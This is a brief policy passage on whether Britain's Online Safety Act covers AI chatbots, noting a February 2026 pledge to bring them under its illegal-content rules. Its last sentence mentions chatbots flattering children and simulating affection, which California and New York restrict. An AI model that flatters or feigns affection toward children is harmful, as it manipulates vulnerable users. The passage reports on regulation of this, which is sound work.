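Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required the services it covers to protect children from pornography and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. But Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social media and search engines. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time, does not search the web and produces no pornography may fall outside it, even if the conversation is about suicide. In February 2026, Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content. Those rules would cover encouraging suicide, a crime in Britain, but not the flattery and simulated affection that California and New York restrict for children.
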